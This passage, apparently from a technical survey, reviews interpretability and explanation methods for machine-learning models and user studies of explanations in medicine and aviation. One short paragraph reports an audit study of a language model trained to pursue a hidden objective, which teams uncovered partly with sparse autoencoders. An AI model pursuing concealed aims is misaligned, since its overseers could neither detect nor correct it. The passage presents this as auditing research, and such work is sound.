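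Newer methods look for patterns across many attributions instead of judging them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance over a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of different models. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) searches the explanations of many sound recordings for recurring events. The researchers planted five false clues in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method described three clearly, described the fourth too vaguely (as a continuous sound instead of wind), and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, but four shortcuts are too few to estimate a detection rate reliably, and all were sounds that a person can name.

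### The impossibility theorem

Some of these failures would remain even with a better implementation of SHAP or integrated gradients. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the credit such methods assign to a feature cannot, in general, show how the model responds to changes in that feature.

The theorem applies to every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. The theorem also assumes that the baseline includes values some distance from the input, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple behaviour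 elsewhere, as neural networks of moderate size usually are.

Suppose two models have a single feature $x$, with input 1 and baseline 0. Model A outputs $x$. Model B outputs $2x$ up to $x = 0.75$, then falls at the same rate, reaching 1 at $x = 1$. Both models go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives $x$ a credit of 1 in both. Yet a small increase in $x$ from 1 raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. The proof generalises this to many features by constructing a model with any chosen behaviour near the input and any chosen credit.

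Suppose engineers use the credit to decide whether a network is sensitive to the pixels of a hospital's token. Let the sensitivity of their rule be the probability of flagging a network that does respond to these pixels, and its specificity the probability of clearing one that does not, each for the least favourable network. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

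If a rule is guaranteed to flag 90% of the networks that respond to the token, the most it can be guaranteed to clear is 10% of those that don't. Flagging networks at random 90% of the time, without examining them, would do just as well. A credit of zero therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores a feature.

This is a worst-case result, and training might produce networks for which the credits are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attributions could predict which way the output moved and whether it moved much at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image test was hard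 because each feature was a single pixel, and credits for a whole region might be more informative.

The theorem does not cover methods that are not complete, such as plain gradients, which do reveal how a model responds to sufficiently small changes. *VARSHAP* (2025) tries to fix SHAP with a variant that measures variation close to the input, so that the model's behaviour far from it no longer affects the attributions.

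### Changing the input to test a hypothesis

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a simpler answer. Engineers who want to know whether the output depends on a feature can change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and engineers want to detect a response larger than $\varepsilon$ to changes of up to $\delta$. If they try $n$ random changes, they never flag a model that doesn't respond at all, and they detect one that does respond with probability at least

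$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five queries have a 92% probability of detecting a response. The number of queries needed rises steeply if several features can change together, to about 20,000 for the ten pixels of a watermark. The guarantee also requires a limit $L$ on how fast the output can change, which may be hard to establish for a large network.

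Engineers who suspect that a network relies on a particular object in the image can avoid most of this work by treating the object as one feature that is either present or absent. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 2022 to find out which of their networks relied on the tag. They added the tag, counted the changed answers, and used the result to judge the heat maps.

Attribution is therefore most useful for suggesting which part of the input to change in a test. Suppose heat maps of several false alarms mark the metal token. Engineers can cover the token in 300 randomly chosen X-rays that contain one and run the network again. If no answer changes, they can be 95% confident that covering the token would change fewer than about 1% of answers on similar images. If some answers change, the edit itself may be the cause, so they should also cover a patch of the same size elsewhere and compare the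 results. They can separately test whether the token can cause false alarms by adding it to X-rays without one.

A clear negative result applies only to the token, since a network can recognise the hospital from many other parts of an X-ray. If the result is positive, engineers still need to measure how often the network is wrong without the token, which requires labelled X-rays from places that don't use it.

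## Explaining what a model has learned as a whole

Some types of model have a form that people can read, so engineers don't have to piece together a general picture from explanations of single outputs.

### Generalised additive models

A generalised additive model (GAM) calculates a separate score for each input feature and adds the scores up:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

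Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the training algorithm fits to the data. If the model predicts whether a patient will die, $g$ usually converts the probability into log odds, so a total score of $s$ means a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Since each curve depends on only one feature, engineers can plot them all, and together the plots show the complete model. A variant called GA²M adds terms for selected pairs of features, and engineers can draw these terms as heat maps.

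Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained both kinds of model on the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, 11% of whom died. They used 46 features per patient to predict the risk of death, so that hospitals could admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. In the GA²M, the score for age is −0.27 up to about 50 and rises to +0.35 at 86. This difference of 0.62 multiplies the odds of dying by $e^{0.62}$, or about 1.9, whatever the patient's other features are, except for the few that the model pairs with age.

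### The asthma case

Another curve in the same model gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, the opposite of what doctors would expect. The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died at a lower rate than others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might send them home without the care that had kept their risk low.

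An ordinary test set cannot expose this mistake. The test patients received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treats asthma as protective will predict their deaths slightly better than one that doesn't.

Researchers first saw the pattern in the 1990s. Neural networks were the most accurate models in that project, but a program that learned readable rules from the data found the rule that asthma lowers risk. The team concluded that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as retraining it without the asthma patients, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. They therefore rejected the networks and chose logistic regression, a GAM in which every curve is a straight line.

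The GA²M later revealed other patterns that needed correcting, as it also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, who may get treatment earlier and more aggressively. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s networks had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but the team didn't notice because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it.

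The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and the researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently considered such rates normal and entered them as 0, the value recorded for 91% of patients. If a hospital entered a measured rate of 80, there would be no data for similar rates to support the model's score, although 80 is well within the overall range.

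Caruana and colleagues describe repairing the asthma term either by deleting it or by having experts redraw it. In an invented example, a patient's other scores add up to −1.0, which means a 27% risk of death, and asthma contributes −0.2, so the model predicts 23%. Deleting the term raises the prediction to 27%, and having experts set it to +0.5 raises it to 38%. The experts have to base their figure on medical knowledge, since the records contain few asthma patients who went without intensive treatment.

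Deleting the asthma term may also leave some of the problem in place, because the curve for wheezing, another of the 46 features, could carry part of the same effect. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes a different repair, in which engineers add a feature highly correlated with asthma and retrain the model, so that asthma by itself would probably raise the predicted risk. This should work if the new feature records why the asthma patients did better, for example that they received intensive care.

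Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model a good one for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die given the care they normally get. The data recorded deaths under that care, so the same model can suit insurers but be wrong for another use with the same patients.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong on some inputs. An explanation can also match the outputs but name the wrong features. For example, models that predict reoffending mostly use age and criminal history, which are correlated with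 race in American data. An explanation model could therefore reproduce their outputs fairly well from race, even if the original models never used it.

Users are also more likely to make mistakes with complicated models. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was as accurate as COMPAS.

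Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate on data with meaningful features, and the hospital results support that view. On the pneumonia data, the GA²M had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two methods that combine many decision trees. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression (0.843) by about 0.02, so they were about as accurate as the GA²M. On a larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the GA²M tied with the better of the tree methods at 0.78. But that model had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to study in full, so Caruana and colleagues examined only the terms that contributed most to individual patients' scores.

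*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) as strong evidence against a general loss of accuracy from using readable methods. The 2026 paper's benchmark covers 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. In classification, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would perform best. A team that finds one readable method inaccurate should therefore try others.

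Interpretable models are sometimes less accurate than black boxes. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a GAM 0.900. A readable predictor built from explanations of the black box lost little accuracy, which counts against Rudin's view that such explanations are a poor substitute. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many features in combination. In collision avoidance, for example, the danger depends on three parameters jointly, and a GA²M can combine only two at once.

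To be adequate, a readable model must meet the requirement, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate model available. If a hospital required an AUC of 0.88, both models in the 2026 study would pass, and the GAM would be easier to check for mistakes like the asthma term. If the hospital required 0.91, only the black box would pass.

None of this helps much with images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. A runway can appear almost anywhere in the picture, so a curve for one pixel's brightness can't describe what a runway looks like. Explanations of image models therefore often use concepts that people can name, such as stripes or a ragged border.

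### Testing a network for a concept

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, engineers take these steps:

1. They collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one case, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
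2. They run all the pictures through the network and record the activations, which are the outputs of the neurons in one layer.
3. They train a linear classifier to separate the striped pictures from the random ones by these activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures, is the concept activation vector $v_C$.
4. For each zebra picture $x$, they calculate how fast the network's zebra score $h$ rises when the activations $a(x)$ move in that direction.
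5. They count the share of zebra pictures for which the score rises.

The quantity in the fourth step is

$$S_C(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Suppose a layer has two neurons and $v_C$ is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one picture is (2, −1), then $S_C$ is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripiness would raise the zebra score. For a picture with gradient (1, −2), $S_C$ is −1.0. If 90 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive $S_C$, the TCAV score is 0.9.

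Even a meaningless collection of pictures produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This removed a misleading result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

The researchers tested TCAV on networks trained to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in captioned pictures, with a different share of wrong captions for each network. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it had relied on the captions. All the networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 people judged from heat maps whether the picture or the caption mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, about as often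 as by guessing.

TCAV also helped identify a possible cause of a known error in a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases (level 1) as moderate (level 2). Its level 1 predictions had a fairly high TCAV score for a kind of aneurysm more typical of level 2. A doctor who saw this result wanted to reduce that concept's influence.

The score has limits as evidence. It counts only the direction of each change, so a network that barely responds to stripes in any zebra picture can score 1.0, the same as one that depends on them. The vector may also represent something else that the example pictures share. If all the example X-rays of chest drains came from one ward, the vector for "chest drain" might partly represent that ward's scanner. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such classifiers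 detect correlations in a network's activations rather than causes.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, engineers can build them in. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed the concept bottleneck model in 2020. One network $g$ estimates a list of concepts from the image, and a second, usually simpler model $h$ works out the answer from the list alone:

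$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = h(\hat{c})$$

For knee X-rays, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint. A doctor who disagrees with one of the estimates can correct it and see how the answer changes. If there are ten concepts and each is present or absent, $h$ has only 1,024 possible inputs, and engineers can check its answer for each. The drawback is that somebody has to label every training image with its concepts as well as its diagnosis.

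In practice, the estimates are usually numbers between 0 and 1, which can carry information beyond the concepts they represent. Suppose $g$ gives a bone spur a value of 0.91 in images from one hospital and 0.95 in images from another. A doctor would read both as "spur present", but $h$ can use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this problem, called leakage, in 2021. It defeats the purpose of the bottleneck because the answer no longer depends only on the listed concepts.

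Engineers can test for leakage by replacing the concept estimates with the true labels. If $h$ uses the concepts as intended, its accuracy should stay the same or improve. If the accuracy falls, $h$ was probably using other information carried by the estimates. Rounding every estimate to 0 or 1 removes most of this information, though the model may become less accurate if the listed concepts don't fully determine the answer.

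Rounding does not stop $g$ from using a shortcut to recognise a concept. For example, $g$ might detect bone spurs partly by recognising the scanner that one hospital uses for severe cases, and would then misjudge them at other hospitals. But a bottleneck lets engineers measure the error rate for each concept at each hospital, which can show where a wrong diagnosis comes from.

### Grouping explanations to find unexpected shortcuts

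TCAV and concept bottlenecks work only with concepts that somebody has thought of. To find unexpected ones, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019) calculated a heat map for every image in a class, shrank the maps to a common size, and clustered them by similarity. A person then had to inspect only a few examples from each cluster.

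In one group of horse photographs, the heat maps highlighted a corner containing a source tag, a kind of watermark, instead of the horse. The tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset. The researchers edited images to confirm that the classifier relied on the tag. Without it, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a photograph of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

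The tag was easy to find because it was always in about the same place, so the heat maps looked alike. Clustering by position would probably miss a watermark whose position varied from picture to picture.

### SemanticLens and the melanoma audit

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) try to describe every neuron in a layer automatically. They use a vision-language model such as CLIP, which gives similar lists of numbers to a picture and a matching phrase, as the second network in *Domino* does.

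For each neuron $k$, SemanticLens finds the images that activate it most strongly and crops them to the part that matters. It passes the set of crops, $E_k$, through the vision-language model $F$ and averages the results:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

Thirty crops per neuron were enough in tests on ImageNet. Engineers can then search the network by typing a phrase. If $t$ is the list of numbers for the phrase and $t_0$ the list for an empty phrase, the best match is the neuron with the highest value of

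$$s(t, \vartheta_k) - s(t_0, \vartheta_k)$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction. In a standard ImageNet classifier, a search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over photographs.

To audit a network against a requirement, engineers write one list of concepts it should use and another of concepts it should not. SemanticLens compares each neuron with both lists, and an attribution method measures how much the neuron contributes to the network's answers. A person needs to inspect the neurons that match neither list.

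The audit found that the network used horns and rough fur to recognise the class "ox", but also palm trees, carts and Indian people, which often appear with oxen in the training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues then generated pictures of palm trees, carts and Indian people with no ox. When the pictures contained only one of the three, the network's ox scores were easy to distinguish from those for real oxen. With all three, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. The researchers also audited 26 other classes, and the network used some background or misleading concept in every one.

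The medical audit examined a network that separates melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Dermatologists check for melanoma using the ABCDE rule: asymmetry, an irregular border, uneven colour, a large diameter and evolution over time. Dreyer and colleagues translated the rule into visible concepts such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and used a vision-language model trained on images of skin.

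They found neurons for several valid signs, including the blue-white veil. They also found that neurons for reddish skin and for blue plasters contributed strongly to the answer "not melanoma", while neurons for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". They tried two repairs. In one, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output. In the other, they removed training images with these artefacts and retrained the network on images with artefacts pasted in at random.

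Both repairs improved accuracy on test images without artefacts, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. But when the researchers added artefacts to the test images, only the retrained network was much less sensitive to them than before. The network with neurons removed was almost as sensitive as before, and a red tint still reduced its accuracy on other skin conditions by over 20%.

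The remaining 472 neurons presumably still carried information about the artefacts, although the audit had not labelled them that way. The labels also did not predict the effect of the tint. If red skin counts as evidence against melanoma, a red tint should have helped the network on conditions that aren't melanoma. The artificial tint may differ from naturally red skin, or other neurons may respond to it in the opposite way.

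Fraunhofer HHI (2025), where the researchers work, compares SemanticLens to knowing the function of each of the more than four million parts of an Airbus A340-600. But aircraft engineers specify what a part must do before they make it, and then test it against that specification. SemanticLens infers a neuron's function after the model is trained, from the images that activate the neuron most. The top 30 images in a dataset of 30,000 are only 0.1% of it, and may be a poor guide to what the neuron does on the rest.

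### SemaLens and aerospace requirements

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes a similar tool for aerospace called SemaLens. The paper starts from the mismatch between requirements written in English and networks that process pixels. A companion tool, REACT, uses a language model to translate a requirement into several possible formal versions, and an engineer picks the one with the intended meaning.

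In their example, a rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. CLIP compares each camera image with two captions, one for being on the path and one for encountering the cone, and a caption counts as true if its similarity to the image exceeds 0.4. A program then checks whether the sequence of images meets the requirement. Engineers could use this to search unlabelled recordings for relevant scenes, or to monitor the rover in use.

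SemaLens would also measure how well a set of unlabelled images covers the features of an ODD. For example, it would count an image as foggy if the image is similar enough to the word "fog". To explain a network, SemaLens would learn a mapping from the network's activations to CLIP's. If the network classifies an object as a truck, engineers could check whether the network also represents the concepts "metallic" and "rectangular". If the network misses a truck, they could check whether its early layers failed to detect these concepts or its final layers misused them.

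The paper sets out a research idea and does not evaluate the tool. The coverage measure depends on how often CLIP is wrong. Suppose 1% of images show fog, and CLIP recognises 90% of those but also labels 5% of clear images as foggy. About 85% of the images counted towards fog coverage would then be clear. Engineers would have to check a sample by hand before relying on the count.

### Sparse autoencoders

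Labelling neurons works poorly when one neuron responds to several unrelated things, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as a common finding. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these meanings. It is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations $a$ as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat{a} = Dz + d$$

Training adjusts $W$, $D$, $b$ and $d$ to minimise $\|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second pushes most $z_i$ to zero. Researchers hope each nonzero $z_i$ stands for a single concept, which they can then label as they would a neuron.

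Sparse autoencoders have helped people find hidden problems in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders among other techniques.

Other findings from 2025 make sparse autoencoders a weak basis for assurance. Paulo and Belrose trained them on the same activations with different random seeds, and in one large case only about 30% of the features were shared. A list of a network's concepts can therefore depend on the auditor's arbitrary choice of seed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that autoencoders produced similarly interpretable features for language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues used the features to classify text, including under distribution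 shift, and found no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Sharkey and colleagues note that current ways of splitting up a network lack solid theoretical foundations.

A sparse autoencoder also leaves part of the activations unexplained. If its reconstruction captures 95% of their variation, a rare but dangerous behaviour could depend on the other 5%.

### From the right concepts to the right behaviour

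Even a correct list of concepts would not show that a network is adequate. The repaired melanoma network represented several of the signs dermatologists use, but its accuracy on melanoma was 72.8%, so it missed more than a quarter of the cases. It may detect the right signs unreliably or give them the wrong weight.

The network also has to detect each concept throughout the ODD. Suppose a neuron responds to the blue-white veil in images from one camera. A camera with warmer colours could make the veil look grey, and the neuron might stay inactive. An audit on images from the first camera would find the right concept and no misleading ones, but the network would miss melanomas at a clinic with the second camera. The vision-language model that supplies the labels could also fail on images from the second camera, so an audit on those images might not reveal the problem either.

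Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's own. The distinction matters most under new conditions, where an explanation that has always given the same outputs as the network can begin to give different ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so engineers should be able to change something and find out that an explanation is wrong.

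One such test changes the network. Engineers replace the activation of neuron $k$ with its average value $\bar{a}_k$, leave the other neurons in the layer alone, and measure the effect on the output:

$$\Delta_k(x) = h(a(x)) - h(a(x) \text{ with } a_k = \bar{a}_k)$$

A large effect shows that the neuron matters for that image. A small one is harder to interpret, because another neuron may carry the same information. It is therefore safer to remove all the neurons with a given label together, and also to change the image itself, for example by pasting in a ruler. Pasting in a ruler measures the network's sensitivity to rulers without assuming that the neuron labels are right, and this kind of test exposed the failed repair of the melanoma network.

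Engineers can also test an explanation by using it to predict errors. According to the TCAV result for eye disease, certain aneurysms make the network more likely to grade an eye at level 1, although they are more typical of level 2. If these aneurysms explain why the network grades mild cases too high, the error should be more common in mild cases that have them than in those that don't. Engineers can record this prediction, then collect new labelled images from another clinic and compare the two error rates. If the rates are the same, the explanation is wrong or does not apply at that clinic. If they differ as predicted, the result supports the explanation and gives the clinic a measured error rate for each group.

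## Whether explanations help people judge a model

A correct explanation makes a system safer only if someone draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers can test whether people do by giving explanations to only some participants and comparing how well the two groups judge the model.

### Who needs an explanation

In its concept paper, EASA lists four groups with different needs: the developers of a system, the authorities who approve it, people such as pilots and air traffic controllers who work with it, and people such as accident investigators who examine its behaviour afterwards. Developers, authorities and investigators all want details of how the model works, so EASA groups their needs as development and post-operational explainability. Pilots and controllers need operational explainability, which means understandable information about how the system reached a particular result,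 provided in time to act on it.

During development, explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, reveal any remaining bias and help rule out unintended behaviour. In operation, an explanation is relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the system's decision is appropriate. An explanation doesn't have to increase trust, and one that warns of a malfunction won't. EASA also considers explanations impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance, so they cannot replace evidence from data and testing.

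Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, worked out where explanations could enter a safety case. Their example is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. They chose it because it had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for the best readable model, and then used explanations to support three claims:

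| Claim | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The training data suit the task | The training cases that most affected one disputed prediction | Of the 15 most harmful cases, 3 were patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours, so the researchers excluded such patients |
| The network relies on valid medical signs | The average importance of each input feature | Level of sedation and oxygen supply came first, while ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero |
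| Small changes do not reverse the answer | Altered versions of one patient's record that reverse the prediction | Each version changed at least 5 of the 25 features |

The first claim mainly concerns developers. The other two also concern regulators, hospital managers and insurers.

Jia and colleagues say that explanations alone can't assure safety and that hospitals will often need clinical trials too. They also accept that one patient can't establish robustness. Even for that patient, finding three altered records with at least five changes doesn't rule out that four changes could reverse the answer.

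The claim about medical signs depends on the judgment of clinicians, who compared the ranking of features with their own knowledge and the medical literature and found that it made sense. Their approval is good evidence only if they would have rejected a ranking from a faulty network, which the study did not test. Experiments can measure how well people reject bad rankings.

### Understanding, trust and correct decisions

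Studies of explanations often mix three outcomes. People may understand a model better, meaning they can predict what it will do. They may trust it more and follow it more closely. Or they may make better decisions by following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured all three in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Everyone who had the model's help saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its formula.

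In the first experiment, each participant assessed twelve apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But they trusted it about as much as people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. On ordinary apartments, they did not follow the model's predictions significantly more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were. On the unusual apartments, people who could see a formula were less likely to correct the model's mistakes.

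The likely reason is information overload. In the fourth experiment, the researchers warned some participants that the apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. In the third, participants gave an estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Designers could use both measures in a real system, but the warning requires a way to recognise unusual cases.

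The participants were members of the public, and both unusual apartments were odd in the same way, so the size of the effect may not be the same for doctors or engineers. The experiments still show that understanding a model better is poor evidence of making better decisions.

### Doctors with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw images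 explaining the predictions.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from this baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

According to MDedge, each case required three judgements, one for each disease. A loss of 11.3 points over three cases is therefore about one more mistake in nine judgements.

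The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed signs of the problem by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But they recovered only 2.3 points of lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study doesn't rule out a useful effect, since 7.2 points would be nearly two thirds of the loss. However, accuracy still fell well below the baseline, so a hospital could not rely on these explanations to protect patients from a biased model.

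Other studies of medical images also found little benefit from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In another, 118 non-experts reported better understanding and more trust when shown how an image would have to change to get a different answer than when shown standard attributions. This alone doesn't show that they would catch more mistakes.

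### Explanations that only persuade

People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong answers. EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that including a human in the process is not enough. An explanation can increase over-reliance and still improve decisions on average.

Suppose a model answers yes or no and is right with probability $a$. If a person accepts its right answers with probability $s$ and its wrong answers with probability $w$, the share of correct decisions is

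$$a\,s + (1-a)(1-w)$$

The table uses invented figures for an explanation that makes people more willing to accept every answer, right or wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if the model is 90% accurate | Correct decisions if it is 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 80% | 50% | 77% | 68% |
| With explanation | 90% | 80% | 83% | 62% |

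An explanation might lead people to accept more of a model's correct answers but catch only 20% of its mistakes instead of 50%. A trial at a hospital where the model is 90% accurate would find that the explanation helps overall, but the same explanation would make decisions worse at a hospital where the model is 60% accurate. In this example, the explanation does harm whenever the model is less than 75% accurate. A trial at one site therefore can't show that an explanation protects against failures at another, unless it separately measures how often people accept wrong answers.

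Some trials cannot show whether explanations help people judge a model. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them more willing to accept the advice would have improved their accuracy.

### Written explanations from language models

Language models can give their reasons in words, which doctors can compare with a scan and their own knowledge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without help or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications,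 or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

| Advice | Accuracy of GPT-4 | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

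(In the last column, the lower figure in each range is for wrong diagnoses with a correct explanation and the higher one for those with a wrong explanation. With step-by-step reasoning, every wrong diagnosis came with a wrong explanation.)

The gain of 12.2 points is large, and radiologists who received step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who received only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as without it (30.6% when the little explanation they received was wrong). The comparison is rough because GPT-4 did not make exactly the same mistakes in each format.

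Some of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step. After the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, the odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a diagnosis alone. But they found no significant benefit in the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. They note that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference.

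The study is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters and that written reasoning can help specialists make better decisions, but weaker evidence that reasoning helps them catch a faulty model. GPT-4 is also an old model now. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot.

When the first suggestion in the list of five diagnoses was wrong, radiologists still followed it most of the time, even though the format resembles normal medical practice and might seem the safest. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in text, and a wrong picture and wrong text together could reinforce each other. People were more likely to question the model when the picture and the text conflicted. The paper also cites evidence that non-experts are more likely to rely too heavily on a model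 because they are less able to judge whether its answer is correct.

Step-by-step reasoning is also a different kind of evidence from an attribution. It is an argument for the diagnosis, and a doctor can check the argument without knowing how the network produced it. But the text may not mention a shortcut that the network relies on, so an assessor can't use the text alone to rule one out.

### Experts who audit many cases

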